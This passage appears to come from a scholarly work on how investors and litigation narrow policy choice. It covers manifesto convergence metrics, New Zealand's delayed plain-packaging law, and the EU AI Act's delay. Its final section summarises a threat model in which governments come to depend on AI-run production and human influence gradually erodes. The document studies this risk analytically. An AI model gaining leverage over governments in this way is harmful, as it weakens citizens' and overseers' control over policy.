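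Reversals are an unrepresentative sample, since governments are most likely to abandon the policies that cause the largest falls in share prices. Reversals also change how officials and investors react later. Officials may become more cautious, as Friedrich's rule implies. If investors come to believe there is a 75% chance that the government will withdraw any policy they dislike, announcing a policy that would lower share prices by 12% if it were certain to stay in place will lower them by only 3%.

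## Party manifestos in open economies: whether programmes have converged

A party's old manifestos can sometimes show what it gave up before a campaign, which share prices on election night can't. Parties in most democracies publish a programme before each election. If fear of investors narrows what governments can do, rival programmes should become more alike as economies open to trade and capital. Political scientists have tested this prediction in Western Europe and other rich democracies, with mixed results.

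### Turning a programme into a number

Most of these tests use data from the Manifesto Project, an international research group whose records go back to 1945. Trained coders split each programme into *quasi-sentences*, each meant to express one political idea, and assign every quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, such as market regulation or welfare expansion. The project treats some categories as right-wing and some as left-wing. If R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing quasi-sentences and N is the total, the programme's left–right score is:

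100 × (R − L) / N

A programme with 20 right-wing and 10 left-wing quasi-sentences out of 100 scores +10, on a scale from −100 to +100. If the party adds another 100 quasi-sentences on farming and the arts, which count as neither left nor right, the score falls to +5. The party seems to have moved towards the centre, although it has dropped none of its earlier statements.

In 2011 the political scientist Will Lowe and colleagues proposed a log-ratio score that avoids this problem:

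log[(R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)]

It gives 0.67 for both versions of the programme, because it depends only on the balance of right and left. But a programme with three right-wing quasi-sentences and no left-wing ones gets 1.95, so a party that barely mentions a subject can look extreme. Neither formula measures how far a policy would go, because a promise to raise a tax by one point can get the same code as a promise to double it.

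The coding is also noisy. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, recalculated the results of an earlier test in which coders worked on the same short extracts. On average, the coders chose the correct category for 47% of the quasi-sentences in a British extract and 60% in one from New Zealand. Some of these errors cancel out in the left–right score, but many remain. Ezrow and Hellwig (2014), in *Responding to Voters or Responding to Markets*, found that only 156 of 252 changes in parties' positions were larger than the estimated standard error. Random error also makes parties look further apart than they are. This error is smaller in longer programmes, so if programmes grow longer over the decades, parties will appear to converge even if they haven't.

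Language models could make manifesto coding much cheaper. Li and Fang tested eight of them on 30,000 quasi-sentences from recent manifestos, mostly with little reasoning allowed. The models chose the exact category 21% to 48% of the time and the right broad policy area 38% to 65% of the time. The best result, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, is close to the lower human figure, but the human coders worked on different texts, and Li and Fang deliberately included many examples of rare categories.

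The gap between recognising the policy area and choosing the correct category was largest for economic policy. A frequent mistake was coding incentives for firms, a right-wing category, as market regulation, a left-wing one. If incentives make up 10% of a programme and a model miscodes half of them this way, the programme loses 5 points on the right and gains 5 on the left, so its score moves 10 points to the left.

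Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego (2025) asked language models to place individual sentences on a policy scale, instead of assigning them to categories, and averaged the answers. For texts that included British manifestos, the best models' results correlated above 0.9 with existing measures. This is encouraging for ranking parties, but correlation is a weak check on the distance between them. A model that placed every party half as far from the centre as it should would halve those distances and still correlate perfectly.

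### Measuring how far apart parties are

The political scientist Russell Dalton proposed a widely used polarisation index in 2008. It places parties from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and gives larger parties more weight:

index = √ Σ vᵢ × ((pᵢ − m) / 5)²

Here pᵢ is a party's position, vᵢ is its percentage of the vote, and m is the average position weighted by votes. The index is 0 if all parties hold the same position and 10 if two parties at opposite ends of the scale each win half the vote.

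Suppose a left-wing party at 2 and a right-wing party at 8 each win 40% of the vote, and a centre party at 5 wins the other 20%. The average position is 5. The left and right parties are each 3 points from it, and (3/5)² is 0.36. Multiplying 0.36 by 40 for each of these two parties and adding the results gives 28.8, whose square root is about 5.4.

| | Positions | Votes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
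| Before | 2, 5, 8 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 5.4 |
| Left and right move inwards | 4, 5, 6 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 1.8 |
| Voters switch to the centre party | 2, 5, 8 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 3.8 |
| All parties move right | 4, 7, 10 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 5.4 |

When the outer parties move inwards, the index falls by two-thirds. It also falls by almost a third when no party changes its programme but voters move to the centre party. If every party moves two points to the right, the index doesn't change, although no party now offers a programme to the left of 4.

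### Whether open economies narrow the choice

Nils Steiner and Christian Martin (2012) studied legislative elections in 24 developed democracies and found that parties stood closer together on economic policy where economies were more internationally integrated. Turnout was lower where the parties were closer. Economic integration made no difference to the distance between the two most extreme parties, but Steiner and Martin considered this a poor measure, partly because it depends on which small parties the coders include. The result does suggest that the narrowing took place mainly among larger parties while more radical programmes remained on offer.

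European integration allows a better comparison, because the European Union gained authority over some policies much earlier than over others. In *European integration constrains party competition in the member states*, Nanou and Dorussen (2013) compared nine policy areas in 18 countries from 1968 to 2005. In member states, parties' positions grew closer in the areas where the EU's role had expanded. They did not in the comparison group of Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and nine later members before they joined. A general change in European politics would probably have affected both groups.

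Large, mainstream and pro-EU parties moved closest to their rivals. They are the most likely to govern, and Nanou and Dorussen argue that a party that defies EU law risks losing credibility with voters. This looks like anticipation, but a party may also stop discussing a policy because its national parliament no longer decides it. Countries may also have joined the EU after their main parties already agreed on much.

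*What Moves Parties* (Adams, Haupt and Stoll, 2008) found that, in eight Western European countries between 1976 and 1998, parties of the centre and right adjusted their positions to public opinion and the global economy, while left-wing parties showed no consistent response to either. If fear of investors had caused the convergence, left-wing parties should have moved most, which is nearly the opposite of this pattern. Adams and colleagues attributed the difference to the left's stronger ideology and the influence of its members.

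Ward, Ezrow and Dorussen (2011) argued in *Globalization, Party Positions, and the Median Voter* that such a test can miss the constraint because it doesn't account for where voters stand. In their model, a left-wing party believes that voters will find its programme implausible if it goes too far left for an open economy. This limit holds the party back where voters are left-wing and it would like to go further, but makes no difference where voters are fairly right-wing, because the party already stays within the limit to win votes.

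They tested the model in 15 countries from 1973 to 2002. They used surveys in which people placed themselves from 1 (left) to 10 (right), and an index of economic globalisation that runs from 0 to 100. For each extra point of globalisation, the estimated movement of a party's left–right score was:

1.78 − 0.346 × voters' average position

In the most left-wing electorate, at 4.31, going from the least to the most globalised economy moved a party about 14.6 points to the right, a large shift equal to roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation of party positions. But the estimated shift is zero for an electorate at about 5.1, and the average electorate was at 5.48, so in a typical country more globalisation went with programmes slightly further to the left. The model doesn't predict this leftward shift, which may partly result from fitting a straight line.

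Spain and Italy had the left-leaning voters and open economies that should produce the strongest constraint, whereas voters in Denmark and Finland stood to the right of the average. When Ward and colleagues omitted voters' positions, the effect of going from the least to the most globalised economy shrank to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. A study that finds no average effect may therefore have combined a few constrained countries with many unconstrained ones. But a result that depends so heavily on one additional variable is rather fragile.

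Ezrow and Hellwig asked a different question, whether parties still move when voters do. They found no significant pattern among all parties in 18 countries between 1977 and 2009. Among parties that had at some point led a government, however, a one-point move by the average voter was associated with a move in the same direction of:

3.65 − 4.55 × globalisation

Globalisation is measured here on a scale from 0 to 1. At France's 1988 level of 0.57, governing parties moved by an estimated 1.06 points for each point that voters moved. At its 2007 level of 0.75, the estimate was 0.24 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Left-wing and right-wing parties did not differ much in this respect.

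A second dataset, based on where voters thought the parties stood, led to the same conclusion. But the effect was not significant when Ezrow and Hellwig included parties that had served only as junior partners in government. They also had no yearly measure of what investors wanted, and a party that stops following voters may be following investors, its own activists or official forecasts.

Governments' policies may also differ from their manifesto promises. *Responsiveness, If You Can Afford It* finds that governments in western democracies generally change policy when voters' preferences shift, though more strongly when the economy is doing well. Weak growth may therefore limit governments more than openness does, at least in some periods.

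### Programmes after 2008

Most of these studies rely heavily on elections before the financial crisis. *Polarisation or convergence* (Traber 2024) extends the record to 239 elections in 28 European countries between 1980 and 2021. On average, parties' economic positions converged until about 2000 and then moved apart, especially after 2008. The earlier convergence was strong in Austria, Denmark, France, Hungary, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but almost absent in some countries.

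Traber found that parties took more distinct positions in bad economic times. When economic growth was 5 percentage points lower, a party stood about 1.25 points further from the average on a 200-point scale. This was probably because voters cared more about the economy. In late 2007, 17% of Europeans named it among their country's most important issues, and by early 2009, 49% did. When Traber took this concern into account, the direct effect of growth largely disappeared. But positions on welfare did not move apart in downturns.

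Some of the apparent divergence could come from parties writing more about the economy, because the measure divides economic statements by the length of the whole programme. Traber repeated the analysis with only economic statements as the base, and growth and unemployment each still had an effect when tested separately.

In the eurozone, party programmes moved sharply apart in Ireland and Portugal while governments were losing room to choose. Both governments had accepted rescue loans from European lenders and the International Monetary Fund, on conditions that limited their budgets. Gross and Schäfer (2017), in *What moves party systems in times of crises*, used experts' judgements of party positions and concluded that the euro crisis had only partly changed party competition. The crisis evidently didn't force all parties into one programme, but the variety of programmes doesn't show that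 governments were free to choose.

Limits on policy can even make party programmes diverge. If a country's commitments rule out most of what a radical party wants, the party may gain more by pleasing its core supporters than by looking ready to govern.

### Other reasons for programmes to grow alike

Party programmes may have converged because voters' views have. Dreyer and Bauer, in *Does voter polarisation induce party extremism*, argue that parties take more extreme positions when voters are more divided, especially if their supporters are likely to abstain rather than vote for a moderate programme. If so, a less divided electorate should produce more similar programmes even without pressure from investors. Researchers can check this with surveys, but voters may also have given up on policies they think investors would defeat. Ward and colleagues considered this possibility and found no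 significant evidence that globalisation had changed party positions by changing voters' views.

Party programmes may also converge when an old dispute ends, whether because a policy worked or because one side lost the argument. Right-wing parties have little reason to propose abolishing a public pension that nearly everyone likes, and parties have less reason to debate how the state should run its steelworks once it has sold them.

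Conflict may also have moved to immigration and national identity. A party that gives half its programme to migration has less space for the economy, so its measured economic position will move towards zero if the researcher divides by the programme's total length. The general left–right score can hide the same shift because it combines economic policy with law and order and traditional morality. Parties may converge on taxes and diverge on culture while the distance between their overall scores stays the same.

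Inequality is another possible cause. According to *Income inequality and party (de)polarisation*, rising inequality outside the United States brings parties' economic positions closer together. Poorer people vote less, so left-wing parties gain less from a distinctive programme. Inequality and globalisation have risen together in many countries, so their effects are hard to separate.

### When distance conceals constraint

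A severe constraint can leave the distances between parties unchanged if every party drops the same policy, as in the last line of the table above. Ward and colleagues' model also predicts a weaker version of this effect, in which the limit forces the left-wing party to the right and its rival can move further right too, though by less. If the left moves 3 points and the right moves 1, the gap narrows by only 2 points, which understates what the left gave up.

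Parties may also promise what they don't expect to deliver. A small party that will never govern can offer to cancel the national debt at no risk to itself. In Greece, the left-wing party Syriza won the January 2015 election on a promise to end austerity, but that summer its government accepted a new rescue loan with further cuts and tax increases. Whether or not Syriza's leaders had believed they could get better terms, a researcher who judged the winner's options by the distance between party programmes in January would have greatly overestimated them.

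### Counting the policies that disappear

A better measure would record the policy instruments in each programme, such as a wealth tax or a state investment bank, rather than the shares of left-wing and right-wing sentences. Labour's scheme to bring British savings home took up only a small part of its 1987 manifesto, so dropping it by 1992 would barely change the party's left–right score. A researcher could list every instrument that any party proposed at each election and track each one over time.

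Suppose a country has a left-wing party and a right-wing party that take turns in government, and a small green party that has never governed.

| Instrument | Proposed at first election by | Proposed ten years later by |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on capital leaving the country | Left | Nobody |
| Wealth tax | Left, Greens | Greens |
| State investment bank | Left | Left |
| National minimum wage | Left, Greens | Nobody |
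| Lower corporate tax | Right | Left, Right |
| Training vouchers | Nobody | Left |
| Grants for new firms | Nobody | Right |

Capital controls and the minimum wage have disappeared from every programme, and two milder policies have replaced them. The parties proposed five instruments at each election, but the equal totals don't mean that voters have as much choice as before. The left-wing party has also dropped the wealth tax, so neither of the parties that govern proposes one today. The Greens still do, so the policy evidently still has supporters, which helps answer Polsby's objection that researchers can invent any non-event they like.

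The researcher then has to find out why each policy disappeared from the manifestos. The minimum wage, for example, may have disappeared because its supporters won and it became law. Other policies may have failed when a government tried them, become obsolete, or passed to the EU. Only the remaining cases might reflect constraint, and for those the researcher would need drafts, party archives or interviews.

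Before looking at the results, independent experts could sort the instruments into those likely to provoke a bad reaction from investors (the exposed group) and the rest. Suppose that over twenty years 12 of 40 exposed instruments (30%) disappear from manifestos, but only 6 of the 40 others (15%) do. The exposed group has then lost about 6 more instruments than it would have at the other group's rate. If the difference is much smaller in countries less open to capital, fear of investors becomes a more likely explanation. However, the exposed instruments may still have been worse policies, which parties in open economies found out sooner.

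The results would depend on how finely the researcher classifies policy instruments. If a wealth tax of 5% and one of 0.5% count as the same instrument, a party can give up most of the policy without changing the measure. Recording rates and thresholds would help where programmes state them, but many don't.

Language models could search thousands of programmes for each policy instrument, but a missed mention could make it look as if an instrument had been dropped. If a model finds 90% of mentions and only one party proposes an instrument, the model will wrongly report it missing 10% of the time. Requiring it to be absent from two elections in a row would reduce this to 1% if the errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because a party that uses an unusual name for a tax will probably use it again. People would therefore have to check the apparent disappearances, which are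 far fewer than the sentences in the manifestos.

The method, like interviews with former ministers, misses options that never came up. Looking at programmes from other countries can reveal some of these, but not a policy that parties everywhere avoided because they feared the same investors.

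## Plain tobacco packaging and investor arbitration: measuring regulatory chill

A government that fears a reaction may delay a policy instead of dropping it. If it announces the policy and then takes years to pass it, researchers can compare the dates. Laws requiring plain cigarette packets are a well-documented example, because New Zealand's ministers said publicly in 2013 that they would wait to see how Australia's law fared against legal challenges.

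*Regulatory chill* occurs when a state weakens, delays or abandons a rule because it fears legal claims against it. Most of the argument about it concerns *investor-state arbitration*. Under an investment treaty, a foreign company that believes a state has damaged its investment can seek compensation from a private tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, without going through the state's own courts. More than 3,500 investment agreements allow such claims, according to *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions* (Milsom, Smith and colleagues, 2021).

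### Australia and Uruguay

Australia announced plain packaging in April 2010 and passed the law in November 2011. The law bans logos, brand images and promotional text, and requires graphic warnings on 75% of the front of a packet and 90% of the back. According to Tobacco in Australia's *Legal cases initiated by tobacco industry*, four large tobacco companies challenged the law in the High Court. The court dismissed their case in August 2012.

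Philip Morris also challenged plain packaging under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Its subsidiary Philip Morris Asia began the claim in June 2011, five months before Parliament passed the law. In December 2015 the tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether plain packaging breached the treaty. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) explains that the tribunal found the company had moved its Australian business under the Hong Kong subsidiary only after the dispute arose.

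In a parallel case begun in 2010, Philip Morris used a Swiss investment treaty to challenge Uruguay's larger health warnings and a rule that allowed only one version of each cigarette brand. The tribunal rejected the claim on its merits in July 2016.

Five countries separately complained about Australia's law to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only governments can bring cases. A government that loses there has to change its rule but doesn't have to compensate a company. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* dates the final decision, in Australia's favour, to June 2020. Ukraine, which later withdrew, had made the first complaint more than eight years earlier.

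### New Zealand waits

New Zealand's health ministry assessed the legal risk before the government committed itself to plain packaging. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2012) reports that the foreign ministry saw a "reasonably high risk" of a WTO case or an arbitration. Defending a WTO case would cost an estimated NZ$1.5 million to NZ$2 million, and an average arbitration NZ$3 million to NZ$6 million. Introducing plain packaging would cost the government about NZ$200,000, so defending it in arbitration could cost 15 to 30 times as much. Even NZ$6 million is a small sum for a national government, and the greater danger was compensation, which the ministry could not estimate.

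In April 2012 the New Zealand government agreed in principle to follow Australia. New Zealand Cabinet's *Plain Packaging of Tobacco Products* (2013), the minute of the final decision, dated 18 February, records that ministers adopted the policy and noted that, if necessary, they could delay the law or its regulations until the Australian cases ended. Tariana Turia, the associate health minister, announced this the next day and said in *Govt moves forward with plain packaging of tobacco products* (Turia 2013) that the government would "wait and see what happens with Australia's legal cases". The prime minister, John Key, went further that day and said the legislation might not proceed if Australia lost.

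Turia still wanted a bill in Parliament that year. In *Tobacco Plain Packaging* (Turia 2013), a paper for a Cabinet committee, she called it an important signal of commitment and noted that its passage would leave time for the WTO cases to become clearer. The Cabinet Legislation Committee approved the bill in December 2013 and proposed that Parliament enact it by 31 August 2014. But the committee added in its minute, *Smoke-free Environments (Tobacco Plain Packaging) Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Cabinet Legislation Committee 2013), that the timing would have to take account of the WTO proceedings.

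A parliamentary committee finished examining the bill in August 2014. Its second reading, the next stage, came almost 23 months later. The bill became law in September 2016 and took effect on 14 March 2018, the latest start date it allowed.

### Counting the months

In *Regulatory Chill*, the law professor Jane Kelsey compared the two countries' progress (Kelsey 2018). Her dates give the following intervals, in calendar months from each government's announcement.

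| Stage | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to bill | 16 months | 20 months |
| Bill to law | 3 months | 33 months |
| Law to entry into force | 13 months | 18 months |
| Total | 32 months | 71 months |

New Zealand took 39 months longer, and 30 of those months fell between the bill's introduction and its passage. We would expect the extra time to fall there if ministers were waiting for a ruling, since they had already settled the policy and written the bill.

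Australia may be too demanding a standard, because its Parliament passed the law unusually fast. New Zealand's progress can also be measured against its own timetable. The bill became law two years and two weeks after the August 2014 target. An election in September 2014 explains some of this delay, but hardly two years of it. However, the ministers who set the target already knew they might deliberately miss it, so it may never have been a serious forecast.

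The proposal gap would not reveal this constraint, because New Zealand proposed and eventually passed nearly the same law as Australia. If fear of litigation constrained the government, it delayed the law but barely changed its contents.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose plain packaging is worth 10 units a year to a government, and a ruling on another country's identical law is a year away. The government thinks the other country has a 30% chance of losing. If the other country loses and the government has already legislated, the government will suffer a net loss of 60 units.

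Legislating now, a year before the ruling, brings an extra year of benefits if the other country wins, worth 7 units on average (70% of 10). It also brings an expected loss of 18 units (30% of 60), so the government waits. If the ruling were three years away, the extra benefits would be worth 21 units and the government would legislate at once. It would do the same with a one-year wait if the rule were worth 30 units a year. An economic model in *Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements* similarly predicts chill when the losses from having the wrong regulation are intermediate, but not when they are very high.

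In the example, the government becomes less willing to wait as the expected wait grows. This fits what happened in New Zealand in November 2015, when ministers reviewed the bill. *Standardised Tobacco Product Packaging* (2015), from the Offices of the Minister of Trade and Associate Minister of Health, explains that in 2013 ministers could reasonably have expected the WTO cases to end in 2015. An appeal could now last until mid-2017, and waiting for it before drafting regulations would delay plain packaging until at least 2019. Britain and Ireland had passed similar laws in March 2015, and nobody had challenged those laws at the WTO or in arbitration. The ministers saw "as yet no clear need to delay" and proposed to start drafting.

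Philip Morris lost its Australian case five weeks after a Cabinet committee considered that paper. Waatea News' *Plain packaging law sooner than later* (2016) reports that Key cited the defeat the following February, when he announced that the bill would return to Parliament. But ministers had begun to move before the award, so it may not have been what ended the chill. The award also gave them little information about whether plain packaging was lawful. It may still have reassured them, because a company that rearranged its ownership to sue New Zealand could now expect to lose too.

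### Fear, prudence or an excuse

Kelsey describes the National Party, which led the government, as lukewarm about plain packaging. Pressure for the policy came largely from Turia's Māori Party, whose support agreement with National included work on it. The lawsuits may therefore have given National a respectable reason to delay something it didn't much want. But Marama Fox, who succeeded Turia as co-leader, said in the Māori Party's *International tobacco case should encourage plain packaging here* that the companies' legal action had dissuaded the government from passing the law. She had no obvious reason to make excuses for National, though blaming tobacco companies was also easier than accusing her party's partner of bad faith.

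Even if ministers did respond to the legal risk, people disagree over what to call that response. A government expert told a tribunal examining New Zealand's trade policy that such waiting reflected "prudent decisions based on risk assessment". Kelsey, an expert for the other side in those hearings, calls it chill. Both descriptions fit the example above, where the government waits because waiting is the better option. Waiting counts as constraint if ministers would have acted sooner without the threat of a claim, even if the decision to wait was sensible.

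The legal advice would be the best evidence, but most of it is secret. Officials removed everything under the heading "Litigation risk" from the published version of the November 2015 paper. The 2012 impact statement gives the foreign ministry's overall view, but the reasoning is withheld under the same legal exemption. After the law passed, RNZ's *Govt confident it can send tobacco companies packing* (2016) reported that the government thought it could win any case. If its lawyers were equally confident in 2013, fear of losing was not a good reason to wait, though the cost of a long case might have been.

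### Three ways a claim can deter

Officials may soften or drop a rule because they expect a claim, even though no company has mentioned one. This is *anticipatory chill*, the hardest form to detect because officials may never draft the rule. A government may also back down after a company threatens or sues it, in which case there is usually a letter or a legal filing. A claim against one country may also lead others to hold back, which researchers call *cross-border chill*.

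New Zealand waited mainly because of the cases against Australia, but the industry also threatened it directly. British American Tobacco told New Zealand's Parliament in 2014 that the law would entitle companies in its group to an award, and Kelsey calls the industry's threats aggressive but vague. *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health policymaking* reports that, according to South African trade officials, their government also delayed plain packaging, by about two years, until it knew the results of Australia's cases. One official asked why a country would adopt a rule only to reverse it if Australia lost.

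Canada is the usual example of a government that abandoned plain packaging. The government was considering the policy in 1994 when Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds threatened claims under the new North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and it then dropped the plan. But in 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down much of the country's ban on tobacco advertising, which also gave the government a domestic legal reason for caution. Canada finally introduced plain packaging in 2019. A researcher studying the case in 2010 would have recorded what now looks like a 25-year delay as an abandoned policy.

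One part of a government can also raise a specific threat of arbitration with another. In 2020 Peru's Congress passed a bill to suspend road tolls during the pandemic, and the government asked the Constitutional Court to strike it down. Rao quotes the economy minister, María Antonieta Alva, who said she wanted to avoid likely arbitration claims, lawyers' fees and compensation. Her concern is on record only because Congress had already passed the bill. The court ruled the bill unconstitutional.

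### What Canadian officials knew

Canada has faced many investor claims under NAFTA, so its officials should know the risk of arbitration as well as anyone. Two sets of interviews gave quite different impressions of how much they think about that risk.

*Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (Van Harten and Scott, 2016) examines how ministries check proposed rules before adopting them. According to IISD's summary, the study drew on confidential interviews with 51 policy insiders, most of them current or former officials in environment or trade ministries, mainly in Ontario. Ministries had changed their decision-making to account for possible investor claims, and trade officials and lawyers had gained influence over other ministries' proposals. Several interviewees suspected trade officials of inventing the risk themselves, because the officials warned of claims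 by industries that had never raised the matter.

A later chapter by Scott and Van Harten (2017) adds that possible claims threaten officials' careers as well as public money, but that officials could overcome this pressure when politicians were strongly committed to a measure. This is consistent with what happened in New Zealand, where a weakly committed government delayed its law, and in Australia, where the government went ahead while Philip Morris was suing it.

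Christine Côté reached nearly the opposite conclusion in her London School of Economics doctoral thesis, *A chilling effect* (Côté 2014). She interviewed Canadian regulators of health, safety and the environment, and argued in an article of the same name (Côté 2018) that investment treaties were not chilling their work. Regulators were generally unaware that the treaties existed, despite the many NAFTA claims.

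Both studies could be right. A regulator who has never heard of investment treaties can't be holding back for fear of them, so Côté's interviews are good evidence against anticipatory chill when rules are first drafted. But that regulator's proposal may later reach a trade lawyer, who weakens it and gives some other reason. Asking only regulators would miss this, while asking people involved in trade vetting could make it seem more common than it is. Neither set of interviews shows how many rules changed. Both also have the same weakness as Fairfield's interviews in Chile, which is that people explain old decisions with hindsight.

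### Looking across many countries

Berge and Berger (2019) complained in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill*, an early version of their research, that the evidence for chill consisted mostly of anecdotes and case studies. A study of many countries can show whether New Zealand and South Africa were typical.

In *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020), the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke used the tobacco disputes to examine whether a claim against one country slowed the spread of the contested rule to others. Her results suggest that governments were slower to adopt such a rule while its legality was in doubt, but she considered the challenge to their sovereignty limited.

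A short study period can make a delay look like abandonment. Suppose that four countries a year would normally adopt plain packaging, but only one a year does during a four-year dispute. By the end, 12 adoptions are missing. If seven countries a year adopt it over the next four years, three more than normal, they make up all 12 and the dispute only delayed adoption. If the rate merely returns to four a year, the total stays 12 below what it would have been without the dispute. A researcher who stops counting when the dispute ends can't tell which will happen.

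Berge and Berger (2021), in *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation*, used two new datasets to test whether claims against environmental measures affected later environmental regulation in the countries that companies had sued. They also examined the role of bureaucratic capacity, roughly how well a state's officials can do their jobs. Capacity could either weaken or strengthen the deterrent effect of claims. A state with good lawyers can defend its rules and draft them to survive a challenge, but it is also more likely to have someone who reads the awards and warns colleagues about them. A ministry that doesn't follow arbitration can't be deterred by it, at least until a company threatens to sue.

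Poorer states also have less money for a defence that could cost millions. Milsom and colleagues consider them especially vulnerable for this reason, but found very few empirical studies of any kind, which they attribute to the difficulty of studying nondecisions. Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped Uruguay, so its victory is weak evidence of what a small state without a rich ally would do.

A study of countries that companies have sued also leaves out those that avoided a claim by giving way early. This problem affects *Defrosting Regulatory Chill* (Garcia Sanchez 2023), which uses 25 years of dispute data to challenge the view that treaties deter governments from changing energy policy. Frequent disputes show that many governments acted despite the risk, but, as in the studies of EU lobbying, the data leave out laws that governments never proposed.

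### The end of oil and gas

Companies could seek much more compensation over climate policy than over cigarette packaging. Tienhaara (2017) argued in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* that fossil fuel companies could copy the tobacco industry by using a claim against one country to delay climate policy in others. Delay might be worth more to them than winning, since an oil field earns money every year it stays open.

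The clearest evidence since then comes from ministers. In 2020 Denmark decided to end oil and gas production by 2050. Its climate minister, Dan Jørgensen, later said an earlier date would have meant paying companies very large sums. New Zealand's climate minister, James Shaw, said full membership of an alliance of countries ending oil and gas production would have exposed his country to investors' claims. Jørgensen's remark suggests a proposal gap measured in years, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from treaties, because a Danish court might also have awarded compensation to companies that lost their licences early.

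Some governments have tried to reduce the risk by changing their treaties. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* counts about 300 investment agreements that states have renegotiated or ended. In 2025, Britain and the European Union left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors. If governments then adopted climate rules they had shelved, that would be good evidence of earlier chill. But the treaty generally protects existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves, so fear of claims may fade too slowly for a simple before-and-after comparison to work.

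### Lost regulation or useful discipline

Critics of investor-state arbitration see these cases as a way for private companies to block regulation. Even a company that loses its claim may gain years of sales under the old rules, and countries it never sued may delay their own rules too. Defenders reply that treaties deter only measures that discriminate against foreigners or are badly drafted. The Kluwer post calls regulatory chill a "myth" and cites Philip Morris's defeats as evidence.

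Those defeats show that a public health rule can survive arbitration, but not that other governments expected it to survive or that none of them waited for the outcome. The treaty between New Zealand and Hong Kong has an exception for public health measures that don't discriminate arbitrarily. On the defenders' account, that treaty should not have deterred plain packaging, which applied to every brand. But New Zealand's ministers also worried about the WTO, and according to their minutes, the timing of the law depended mainly on the WTO cases. Critics who attribute the whole delay to investor arbitration therefore overstate its effect.

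They may also blame treaties for effects that actually come from fear of losing investment. In 1995, while buying Uzbekistan's tobacco company, British American Tobacco delayed completing the investment until the government had replaced planned restrictions with the company's own voluntary code and halved the cigarette tax. Milsom and colleagues suspect that such pressure is more widespread than fear of arbitration. The two can also combine, because a government may fear a claim by a company its country depends on even if the legal case is weak. *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2023) uses arbitration cases to study how cross-border production networks constrain governments.

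Comparing countries with and without investment treaties would not by itself show whether the treaties deter tobacco regulation. A government that never meant to regulate tobacco gives up little by signing a treaty that protects tobacco companies. If treaty countries adopt fewer rules, their governments' original preferences may be the reason, rather than the treaties.

A better comparison would track changes over time and include several rules in the same countries. Suppose that before a dispute, 6% of the countries where a tobacco company could sue adopt plain packaging each year, as do 5% of those where it couldn't. During the dispute the rates fall to 2% and 4%, so the drop is 3 percentage points larger in the countries where a company could sue. If bans on smoking in bars, which nobody has challenged, continue to spread equally fast in both groups, a general loss of interest in tobacco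 control is unlikely to explain the difference.

To test the defenders' claim that treaties deter only bad rules, independent lawyers could grade draft rules for discrimination and poor drafting without knowing which ones governments had delayed. If the claim is right, delays should be concentrated among the rules with poor grades. Researchers could also compare successive drafts to see whether trade lawyers improved a rule, for example by removing a clause that favours domestic firms, or weakened it, for example by shrinking the health warnings.

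New Zealand's withheld advice could be especially useful. If lawyers warned ministers about a flaw in the planned rules and the drafters then corrected it, the case would support the defenders. If the lawyers found no flaw and expected to win, but ministers still waited for Australia, the delay would support the critics, unless National wanted a reason to delay anyway.

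## AI rules and AI taxes: how a narrowing policy space could be detected

New Zealand's ministers feared lawsuits whose parties were known and whose cost had been estimated. A government whose economy runs largely on AI may find it harder to say what it fears. *AI-run production* means making goods and services with AI systems that do most of the work and make most operating decisions. In a country that depends on AI-run production, a policy that might interrupt it could threaten hospital care, wages and tax revenue at once, so officials may stop considering such policies.

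Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how this dependence could come about. They argue that states have served their citizens fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and staff armies and offices. As AI systems take over this work, states would draw more of their revenue from the profits those systems generate. They compare such states to those funded by oil, which have less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax.

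Kulveit and colleagues mostly argue that governments would need citizens less. For policy constraint, it matters more that governments would need the AI systems. The paper doesn't say outright that governments would stop considering some policies. It comes closest in an appendix, which says that concentrated economic power can shift politicians' incentives even without direct manipulation, because politicians want their constituents to prosper. This is Lindblom's argument about private investment, applied to whoever controls AI-run production.

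They also suggest ways to measure the loss of human influence. Their political indicators are the complexity of legislation, the role of AI systems in law, policymaking and security forces, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. Their economic indicators include AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They do not list policies that governments considered and dropped. The indicator for democratic mechanisms could miss these, because a parliament that asks only for what AI companies will tolerate could get everything it asks for and score well.

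### The delay of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Its bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The most extensive duties, on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

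In mid-2025, Out-Law News reported that the Polish government had drafted proposals that included a possible law to "stop the clock" on parts of the EU's AI Act. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year stop on 3 July. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) adds that several EU countries were also pressing for a pause. The next day, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that another official told a parliamentary committee in September that an overall moratorium was "not on the table". On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

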